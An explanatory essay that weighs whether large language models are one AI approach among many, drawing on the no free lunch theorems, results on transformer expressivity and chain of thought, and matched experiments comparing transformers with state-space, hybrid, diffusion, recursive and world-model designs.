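A learner here is a procedure that takes examples with known answers and guesses the answers to other cases. David Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, judged learners only on cases outside their training examples. Loosely put, he proved that for any two learners A and B, there are "as many" possible problems on which A outperforms B as problems on which B outperforms A.

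Suppose somebody wants to predict whether a shop is open from two facts: whether it is a weekday or the weekend, and whether it is morning or evening. That makes four cases. A rule labels each case open or closed, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. After three observations, only two rules still fit:

| | Weekday morning (seen) | Weekday evening (seen) | Weekend morning (seen) | Weekend evening (unseen) |
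|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Open | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Rule 2 | Open | Closed | Open | Open |

One learner notices that the time of day has determined every answer so far and guesses that the shop is closed on weekend evenings. A contrary learner guesses that it is open. Each guess is right under one of the two remaining rules, so each learner averages 50%. The same is true for any other observations, because the three observed cases have eight possible combinations of answers, and each combination leaves two rules that disagree about the fourth case. Every learner therefore gets the fourth case right under eight of the 16 rules.

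With m possible inputs, there are 2^m yes-or-no functions. Let E(A, f) be the share of unseen inputs that learner A gets wrong when the true function is f. The theorem is then:

(1 / 2^m) × Σ E(A, f) = 1/2

The sum runs over every function f, and the result holds for any learner, provided the training examples leave at least one input unseen.

Individual results still vary around this average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of guessing on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of outcomes and 128 strategies for guessing. Every strategy is right on all three mornings in one sequence, on two mornings in three sequences, on one morning in three sequences, and on no mornings in one sequence.

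The theorem even applies to how engineers choose between learners. They usually hold back some examples, test each learner on them and keep the one that does best, a method called cross-validation. Wolpert showed that keeping the one that does worst works equally well on this average.

### What the equal weighting assumes

Counting every function equally amounts to assuming that a separate coin toss decides each answer, so past answers carry no information about new ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that learning is impossible under this assumption, so it is unsurprising that no learner does better than another.

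Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the equal weighting of problems as a mathematical tool, not a claim about real problems. He concludes that a learner does well only if its assumptions match the problems it is given. Critics object that real problems are not uniformly distributed. Wolpert replies that knowing some problems are more common than others doesn't show which learner suits them, and that if we average over all possible ways of weighting the problems, all learners again perform equally well.

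Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the assumption up a level, because Wolpert would need a reason to treat all the weightings equally. This seems right. But they keep a weaker claim that needs no averaging. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. In the example, if the shop does open on weekend evenings, the sensible learner fails and the contrary one succeeds.

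Every such learner must therefore have an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that make it prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) argues that people often cite Wolpert for the claim that one model can't be best at everything, when his result is closer to "you can't learn from data without making assumptions".

### Real data have structure

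Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a single set of assumptions still suits most of the problems people care about. Their reasons are that real data are highly structured and that neural networks tend toward simple solutions.

Structure can be measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Fewer than one in 500,000 random sequences of zeros and ones can be shortened by 20 digits or more, so if all functions are weighted equally, almost all of the problems have no usable pattern.

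A model that predicts better than chance can also be used to compress the answers. Storing 10,000 evenly split yes-or-no answers takes 10,000 bits. If a model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9, each answer takes only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and the full list takes roughly 1,500. If the model takes fewer than about 8,500 bits to write down, the model and the compressed answers together are shorter than the original list. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the answers this way in most of their tables of data and in two sets of labelled photographs, which would be extremely unlikely if the answers were random.

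Their other experiments concern the networks' biases. They trained a network designed for photographs, which assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, to predict things like airline delays from tables. Each column of a table became a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special relationship. The network still did well on new rows. They also gave GPT-3 number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, and found that the probability it assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as the formula got longer. The larger versions had a stronger bias toward simple sequences. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters produced repetitive sequences far more often than expected by chance.

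This is convincing evidence against the idea that every problem needs its own kind of learner, but weaker evidence that one learner will be *best* everywhere. The photograph network did well on tables, but the experiment did not test whether a method designed for tables would do better. What counts as simple also depends somewhat on the learner. A network designed for photographs can easily represent "the same shape, further to the left", while another design might need many examples to learn it.

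Goldblum and colleagues also combined two image networks. GoogLeNet did better on small training sets, and a vision transformer did better on large ones. The combined output was c times the transformer's output plus (1 − c) times GoogLeNet's, with a penalty on c so that the transformer contributed only when the data justified it. The combination worked well on both small and large sets. Because it is one system containing two architectures, the result supports the prediction of a single general system more than the prediction of a single architecture.

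Choosing between architectures doesn't need a person either. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could pick the best of 100 million candidate models using 20,000 held-out examples, and that the chosen model's score on those examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on new cases. They acknowledge that training 100 million models would be far too expensive, but a much shorter list would often be enough. The calculation assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones.

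### What is left for specialised architectures

The theorem allows architectures to stay specialised, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. Two learners with different biases must perform differently on some problem, but that problem may be one that never comes up in practice. The proof doesn't show whether an LLM or a rival would be better at controlling a robot.

An LLM's bias also changes with its training. When a user puts a few examples in a prompt, the learner is the whole trained model, with assumptions drawn from trillions of tokens. Adding recordings of robot movement to the training data would give the model different assumptions without changing its architecture. So the theorem can't show that today's weaknesses come from the transformer architecture itself.

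Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, nevertheless thinks the theorem favours specialists. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, adds an argument from limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them.

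The strength of this argument depends on how much the tasks have in common, not on Wolpert's theorem. Suppose one developer trains a specialist on a single task, and another spends the same budget training a generalist on 100 tasks. If training on one task never helps with another and the budget is split evenly, each task gets 1% of the generalist's budget. If 90% of the training helps with every task and the rest is also split evenly, each task benefits from 90.1% of it. A generalist with twice the budget would then have more useful training on each task than the specialist. The RLVR experiments suggest that real overlap varies a lot between subjects.

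Training on several tasks can also harm performance when the tasks require conflicting changes to the same parameters, which Goldfeder and colleagues call negative transfer. They expect that a system trained to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins less well than a specialist, unless it developed specialised parts. Many large models already send each token through only some of their parameters, which they count as specialisation. But if a single network can contain specialists, limited resources are a reason for variety within a system, not necessarily for separate systems.

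### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Other proofs concern transformers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. A network with 60 layers performs 60 rounds of processing before it produces a token, whether the prompt is a sentence or a book. Some problems seem to need more rounds as the input grows.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can take majority votes and the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input's length. For example, TC⁰ includes checking whether a list of votes contains more yeses than noes. A transformer can do this by using attention to average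 all the votes in one layer and then comparing the average with a half.

Tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps is almost certainly outside that class of problems. The effect of each swap depends on where the earlier swaps left the ball, so the obvious method takes one step per swap. The task is an example of simulating a finite-state machine, a device whose only memory is which of a few states it is in, and which updates that state with each new input.

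Writing out intermediate steps, or a "chain of thought", removes the limit. A transformer can write down the ball's position after each swap, then read it when it handles the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps as the number of written steps grows. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | Steps if n = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
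| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰, such as counting votes |
| About log n | About 10 | At most slightly more, and no known problem where it helps |
| About n | About 1,000 | Simulate any finite-state machine, including the five cups |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Decide whether one place is reachable from another along one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

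*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers with no limit on the number of steps they write out can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any algorithm.

The claim that the five-cups problem lies outside TC⁰ assumes that NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰, is strictly larger. Most mathematicians believe this, but nobody has proved it. The cups problem is known to be among the hardest in NC¹, so if the two classes turned out to be the same, a fixed-depth circuit could solve it. The argument about one-way streets depends on similar assumptions about other classes.

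The positive results also depend on conditions. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs assume an idealised form of attention, a slight change to how the network rescales its internal numbers, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that writing out steps lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve inherently sequential problems even when precision is fixed.

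The one-pass limit may also matter little for inputs of ordinary length, because it concerns inputs that grow without end. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds would cover about 1,000 swaps, and 20 would cover about a million. A network with enough layers could therefore handle any list people are likely to give it, even though no fixed number of layers works for every list.

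The computation required may therefore be a more serious limit than theoretical impossibility. Ettinger and colleagues allowed Olmo 3 about 32,000 tokens per answer. Ignoring constant factors, an algorithm that takes n² steps on an input of n tokens would fit within that limit only for inputs of up to about 180 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves say that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is probably impractical.

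### What a network can express and what it learns

Proofs of this kind cover what transformers could do with some setting of their parameters, which training may never find. A proof that transformers can solve a problem therefore doesn't guarantee that a trained one will, although a proof that they can't holds however developers train them. Goldblum and colleagues cite work in which transformers learned shortcuts for sequential problems and then generalised poorly. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that models without practice on zebra puzzles did badly on them, even though the models could write out long reasoning.

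Time horizons are at least consistent with the theory. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra had a far shorter time horizon than an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had with written reasoning. But the two models were tested on different tasks, and writing also helps in ordinary ways, such as by letting a model keep track of a plan.

LeCun also argues that long outputs must go wrong, and Goldfeder and colleagues repeat the argument. It applies the multiplicative barrier from the 20-step example to every token. With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be entirely correct about 0.004% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and can't be undone. If the model noticed and corrected nine errors out of ten, the figure would rise to about 37%. Models trained with RLVR do go back over their work, and horizons could hardly have grown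 from minutes to many hours if every error had made the task fail. The argument helps explain why reliability matters, but it doesn't prove that LLMs can't do long tasks.

None of these results shows that LLMs must level off at a particular practical skill, but they give a reason why another architecture might be more efficient at some tasks. A network that carries a running state from one token to the next can track the cups without outputting intermediate steps. Experiments are needed to tell whether such designs do better overall.

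### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from the history of AI instead of from proofs. He claims that general methods that use growing computation beat methods based on human knowledge in the long run. He reasons that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving, while building in human knowledge of a subject helps early on and then holds progress back.

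He gives four main examples. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, though many chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded about 20 years later by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks learned better detectors from data than the ones researchers had designed for edges and other features.

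The pattern is real, but Sutton chose the cases after knowing how they turned out. Success in these cases is also easy to check, because a program wins the game or transcribes the word correctly. Wei's evidence about easily checked tasks had the same gap. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks two questions that Sutton's essay does not answer: how far the set of problems suited to search and learning extends, and what people should do about problems outside it.

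Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" singles out two methods, search and learning, and doesn't mention LLMs. People sometimes read it as a prediction that LLMs will win, but a chess engine that learns from self-play fits his description as well as an LLM does. Sutton also wants AI that can discover things as people do, rather than AI that contains what people have already discovered. Pretraining on human writing fits that hope rather poorly, and reinforcement learning from a model's own attempts fits it better.

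A general method can also produce a separate system for each task. The chess and Go programs both used search, but neither could recognise speech. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson for this reason. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but they still think a system that predicts protein structures gains from concentrating on proteins.

More recent history gives somewhat more support to the idea of a single architecture, although several approaches can share one architecture. Goldblum and colleagues point out that separate methods for text, images and other data gave way first to several kinds of neural network and then increasingly to transformers.

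### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people seem general to themselves but are highly specialised, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. For example, he said people are terrible at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore enough moves.

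Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, a term from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, means acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis used general intelligence in a weaker sense, to mean having an architecture that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He also found it remarkable that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

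Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it is learning, so the two men are not divided over the no free lunch theorem. They also seem to mostly agree about current LLMs. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both said these models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

Hassabis counts an ability towards generality even if it might need unlimited time and memory. In their reply to him, Goldfeder and colleagues disagree, writing that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

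Hassabis's standard is so easy to meet that it can't support a prediction about which systems will do best. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would meet it, and so would a transformer with unlimited written steps. Two systems can both be able to learn anything in principle, even if one needs a million times as much computation.

The reply about the tiny fraction also has a problem, because it counts possible functions much as the no free lunch theorem does. There are 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of just 20 yes-or-no facts. Almost all of them are patternless lists of about a million answers, which no person or machine could learn from examples, so failing to learn them is not a specialisation that another design could exploit. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that AI should aim only at useful tasks, which excludes nearly all of the functions that make people's share look so small.

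They suggest judging a system by how quickly it learns new tasks. LeCun has since taken a similar position in a post, described by The Decoder, where he says real intelligence lies in solving new problems without previous training. Researchers can test for this ability on finite machines, unlike generality in Turing's sense.

LeCun's chess example is a stronger argument than the one about all possible functions, because chess has plenty of structure and people care about it. A narrow program plays it better than people do, even though people are, as Hassabis says, impressively general. But people wrote that program, and an AI system as general as Hassabis has in mind could also write one and use it to play superb chess.

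## Experiments that compare language models with other architectures

Researchers can prove that one design needs fewer steps than another, but they need experiments to find out which learns more from real data. A fair experiment trains both designs on the same data, at the same size and with the same amount of computation. Researchers have come close to this for state-space models and diffusion models. For most other alternatives, the evidence is a good result on one kind of task.

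### State-space models on copying and recall

A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and uses all of them each time it produces a new one, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size, called its state, and updates it after each token. Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 are the best-known examples. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one full-attention layer needs 512 MiB to hold a text of 32,000 tokens, while a layer with a fixed-size state needs about 1 MiB for a text of any length.

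*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) shows that a fixed-size state limits what a model can repeat exactly. After reading a text, the model has only its state to work from. If the state can take |S| different values and there are D^L possible texts of L tokens, the model can copy at most |S| of them, so on random texts it fails at least 1 − |S|/D^L of the time. A two-layer transformer can copy much longer texts by finding where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original, then outputting the token that comes next.

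In practice, the state is often big enough. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits, which is room for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, at about 16 bits each. The difficulty seems to be learning to use that room. Jelassi and colleagues trained networks of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, and Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. When training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings were longer than that. One transformer, which used a position encoding designed for copying, was still almost perfect at 1,000 letters.

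The same weakness appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Mamba, a state-space model, was slightly better at predicting text than Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same collection. But when the prompt contained a phone book of 70 or more entries and asked for one person's number, the smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). State-space models did well on a different lookup task that named the target before the text, because they could discard everything that didn't match. They struggle when the question comes after the text, because they have to select what to store before processing the question.

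Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at NVIDIA repeated the comparison at a larger scale in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). They trained 8-billion-parameter models on identical data, first on 1.1 trillion tokens and then on 3.5 trillion. They also trained a hybrid that combines both kinds of layer.

| Accuracy (%) | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU after 1.1 trillion tokens | 46.3 | 29.2 | – |
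| MMLU after 3.5 trillion tokens | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| Average of 12 standard tests after 3.5 trillion tokens | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |

Mamba-2 initially scored 17 points lower than the transformer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but the gap almost disappeared with more training. Most of the gap came from the test's format. Mamba-2 had learned about as much as the transformer but had trouble matching an answer to its letter. When the lettered options were removed and the models were scored on the probabilities they gave to the full text of each answer, the two scored 38.2% and 39.2% even after the shorter training.

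More training did not fix the phone-book problem. The transformer was nearly perfect on books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length it had trained on, while Mamba-2 began making mistakes at around 500 tokens. Mamba-2's wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places. Scale nearly eliminated another difference between the architectures but not this one, and the early scores alone would not have shown which would persist.

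### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

A few attention layers are enough to solve the recall problem. Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid used attention in only 4 of its 56 layers, yet it beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests. After further training on long inputs, it looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. The team also predicted that it would generate tokens up to eight times faster than the transformer when the input was long. Its remaining weakness was on three tests that required drawing answers from several documents.

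In hybrid models, the recurrent layers and attention layers seem to do different jobs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers help determine what to retrieve, and the attention layers retrieve it.

Merrill and colleagues, a team led from the Allen Institute, tested a newer hybrid against Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter version. They replaced three of every four layers with a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet, whose state is a grid of numbers, S. Each token updates it as follows:

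S_new = α × S_old × (I − 2β k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the grid unchanged, and k (the key) marks a place in the grid. The new content is v, α makes old content fade, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how the update changes the old content at k. If β is 0.5, the update erases that content, and as β approaches 1, it reverses the content's sign.

The sign reversal matters for problems like the five cups. Suppose one row of the grid has a 1 in the position of the cup with the ball and 0 elsewhere. Let k be 1/√2 for the first cup, −1/√2 for the second and 0 for the rest. An update with β close to 1, no fading and no new content then exchanges the first two entries, as swapping those cups would. Mamba can't do this, so a running state is not enough to solve such problems. The team also proved that hybrids can solve some problems related to running code that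 neither kind of layer can solve alone.

The two models' pretraining was otherwise nearly the same. One had 7.0 billion parameters and the other 6.8 billion, and each trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long inputs, the transformer scored 95.8 and the hybrid 92.8 at 4,000 tokens, but at 64,000 tokens the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9. With a newer method of adapting it to long inputs, the hybrid scored 85.0.

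To see whether the advantage would last, Merrill and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted a standard formula for the loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The exponents α and β, which are not the α and β in the state update, set how fast the loss falls with size and data. They did not differ detectably between the designs. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The transformer therefore needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to shrink the data term to the same value, since (94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) is 1.77.

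If the formula holds, a transformer could match the hybrid by training on somewhat less than twice as much text, and nothing in the fit suggests that it would reach a ceiling that the hybrid would not. In the full projection, the transformer needs 1.3 times as much text at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as much at 70 billion, but this extends the curves far beyond the models used to fit them. At 10²² operations, the 95% interval for the difference in loss still includes zero.

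Instruction training reduced the hybrid's advantage and, in mathematics, reversed it. After fine-tuning on long worked solutions, the hybrid scored 80.5 on MMLU to the transformer's 74.9, but 55.2 on AIME 2025 to the transformer's 57.6. In versions that answer without writing out their reasoning, the hybrid scored 10.2 on AIME after preference training and the transformer 20.4. The cause could be the training recipe, which Merrill and colleagues reused although it was built for the transformer, or the software that ran the hybrid, which was sensitive to small numerical errors. They had not completed RLVR on the hybrid. The experiment is good evidence that hybrids pretrain more efficiently, but it doesn't show that the gain carries over to the long reasoning behind much of LLMs' recent progress.

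Commercial developers have adopted hybrids anyway. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters built on a recurrent layer of this general type, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists 69 such layers alongside 24 with full attention. K3 also has new connections between its layers and other changes, so we can't tell from its performance how much the hybrid design contributed.

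K3 still predicts text, so it counts as an LLM. State-space models looked like a rival approach with its own strengths and weaknesses. Developers then combined them with attention and kept most of the strengths of both. This is some evidence against the claim that language models are one approach among many, at least for designs that fit inside the same network and learn from the same data.

### Diffusion models when data are scarce

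Diffusion language models use the same transformer architecture as standard language models but have a different training objective. In the common "masked" version, training hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, anywhere from almost none to almost all. The network learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, it starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several rounds.

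Earlier studies found that diffusion needed up to 16 times as much computation as next-token training to reach the same loss when every token was new. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods when text runs out and training has to reuse it. They trained 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, using the same transformer design and settings for both.

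After a single pass over 100 million tokens at the recommended size, diffusion models did much worse than next-token models, with a loss of 10.65 against 7.07. Next-token models reached their best loss, 3.71, after 50 passes and then began to overfit, memorising the training text and getting worse on new text. Diffusion models reached 3.55 after 500 passes and were still improving.

A formula for the value of repeated text summarises the difference. If U is the number of different tokens and E is the number of passes, the training is worth this many new tokens:

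D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

The higher R is, the more slowly repeated text loses its value. The team estimated R at about 31 for next-token models and 494 for diffusion models. At these values, 100 passes through a text are worth about as much as new text 31 times as long for next-token models, and 91 times as long for diffusion models. The formula overstates the value of repetition for next-token models, because it allows repetition to become useless but never harmful. It also fits their results less well than those of diffusion models.

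When trained on 500 million different tokens, the diffusion model also beat the best next-token model on seven of nine ordinary tests, including a set of science questions (79.1% against 67.8%). Both models were weak by commercial standards, and several of their scores were not far above guessing.

Whether diffusion would help a frontier developer depends on how much computation it needs to overtake next-token training. The team found that this amount rises with U^2.174, where U is the amount of unique training text, so ten times as much text requires about 150 times as much computation. For the 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining, the formula gives about 10³⁰ operations, assuming that none of the text is repeated. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on those tokens took about 10²⁴ operations.

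That extrapolation is very rough. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, repeated about 150 times. The diffusion model overtook a matched next-token model after about 1.5 × 10²² operations, roughly 70 times fewer than the formula predicts. They compared models of one size, while Prabhudesai and colleagues took the best of many, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Even if the estimate for Olmo 3 is 100 times too high, a company with trillions of tokens of text would have little reason to switch to diffusion. The case for switching is stronger in fields such as robotics and medicine, where data are scarce.

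Researchers also disagree about whether the benefit comes from diffusion itself. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute it to learning to predict tokens in many orders. When they trained a next-token model on 16 orderings of each passage, its loss came close to that of a diffusion model, but randomly hiding some of its input did not help. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise helped next-token models but could not close the gap. By contrast, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) concludes that the benefit comes mainly from dropping tokens at random, and that next-token models can match or beat diffusion when trained with enough of this kind of noise.

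On either account, changing how a next-token model is trained may give it much of the benefit. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) adds that diffusion may beat the usual methods when data is limited and still not be the best method available. For now, diffusion seems more like a source of training techniques than a lasting alternative to LLMs.

### Small recursive networks on ARC puzzles

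Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In 2025 two very small networks did surprisingly well. The first, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, has two recurrent parts that update at different speeds. The second, the Tiny Recursive Model, is a simpler version of it. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the organisation behind the puzzles, the Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It has 7 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a small LLM.

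The Tiny Recursive Model keeps the puzzle x, its current answer y, and a set of working notes z, which are numbers, not text. It updates z several times using all three, then uses z to revise y, and repeats this up to 16 times. Each repetition reuses the same few layers, so the network gets many rounds of processing without many parameters. This is another way around the limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass, and the network doesn't have to write out its steps.

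ARC Prize's *The hidden drivers of HRM's performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) found that the hierarchy in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well. Revising the answer repeatedly and training on the example pairs from the test puzzles mattered much more. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) raises a related doubt about HRM's successor, the Tiny Recursive Model. This model receives an identifier for each puzzle as well as the grids, so it is unclear how much of its score depends on recognising the puzzle.

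Recursion may still be useful for some tasks. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compares several recursive networks with a non-recurrent one. The recursive networks did much better on sudoku and mazes, but the non-recurrent network was competitive on ARC-AGI-1. None of the networks solved more than 12% of ARC-AGI-2, even with two attempts per puzzle.

These results show that high scores on these puzzles don't require a large model, but they aren't a matched comparison with LLMs, which are thousands of times larger and learn from general text. The network's lead in accuracy over most LLMs was also short-lived, since ARC Prize has verified scores of about 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for general models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The network is still much smaller than those models, but it can solve only the kinds of puzzle it was trained on.

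### World models, built and learned

A world model predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. One way to build one is to predict future video frames pixel by pixel, but much of a scene is unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact movement of leaves in the background. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns each part of a video into a list of numbers describing its content. Another network predicts the list for a missing or future part from the list for the visible part. Training penalises errors in the predicted list, so the system does not have to predict individual pixels.

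Unlike with pixel prediction, the first network could make every prediction perfect by giving every video the same list. The model would then be useless, so the training method has to prevent this.

V-JEPA 2, from Meta, uses the design to control a robot. It predicts the state that each possible movement would lead to and picks the movement whose result is closest to the goal. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot using the system moved particular objects on command without having seen them before. This is a strength, because text gives an LLM little training in choosing actions by predicting their physical effects. However, the robot's tasks were short and specific. To show that the design matters more than the data, researchers would need to train a next-token model on the same video and robot recordings.

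Systems that generate pixels also have limitations. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a realistic scene that an AI agent can move through, but only for a few minutes and with a limited range of actions. World Labs, which builds similar systems, says the output of these systems shows what a viewer would see but may not form a consistent space.

LLMs might not need a separate world model if next-token training produces one anyway. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style model to predict the next move in Othello from lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. They found that the network's internal activity represented the state of the board, and that the network used this representation to choose its moves.

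In a later study with a less encouraging result, researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City until their predictions were almost perfect. But the map implied by the networks' internal workings contained nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets. A false map may not matter on familiar routes, but it would if a closed road required a detour.

The two results are compatible. Next-token training can produce an accurate model of the world, but accurate predictions don't guarantee one. Othello has 64 squares and simple, fixed rules, so tracking the board may be the easiest way to predict the moves. A city is much larger, and a network can predict common journeys from a collection of partial rules. The same doubt applies to JEPA, because a system could predict its own abstract states well even if those states left out something important. The New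 York result is therefore a reason to test any of these designs for hidden errors, and it doesn't favour one over another.

### Whether different networks converge

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) summarises it as the claim that networks develop more similar internal representations as they get better at their tasks, even when they differ in architecture, training data and objective, or when one works with images and the other with text. If this is right, the strengths of different designs might also become more alike.

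To compare two networks, researchers give both the same items, sometimes in different forms, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. Each network turns an item into a list of numbers, and items with similar lists count as neighbours. If four of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the first network match four of its caption's ten nearest in the second, the overlap for that item is 40%. Other measures compare the distances between all the items, which is a stricter test of whether the two networks arrange the whole set in the same way.

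Larger networks can score higher on such measures without being more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two causes. On some measures, networks that use longer lists of numbers get higher scores by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours networks with more layers because there are more pairs to compare. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 60-layer networks have 3,600. The paper estimates the effect of chance by shuffling the items so that they no longer correspond. After this correction, the trend toward overall similarity largely disappeared, but neighbours still overlapped more in larger networks.

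The correction may have removed too much. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that applying it to the best match over many layers can make a trend disappear, so whether networks converge on the same overall structure is still an open question. There is stronger evidence that they place the same items near each other, but two networks that both place a cat near other cats may still represent almost everything else differently.

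Some similarity also comes from the architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that networks with random parameters scored 0.864 on one similarity measure, while trained networks scored 0.612. The shuffling test showed that this measure gives inflated scores, so the 0.864 may be partly an artefact. The paper also finds that trained models are more alike in how they represent the input than in how they turn it into an answer, and that they are most alike on hard problems where their reasoning fails.

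Models that represent their input in the same way could still have different abilities. In Waleffe and colleagues' experiment, Mamba-2 had nearly the same knowledge as the transformer but could not find a number in a long phone book. The most useful test of the claim that language models are one approach among many would compare them with systems that learn from actions and their consequences. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension of the hypothesis to such systems as largely unexplored.

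### The scale of the comparisons

Training in each of the main matched experiments took roughly six operations per parameter per training token.

| Comparison | Largest matched models | Operations per model |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid and transformer (Merrill and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Mamba-2, hybrid and transformer (Waleffe and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²³ |
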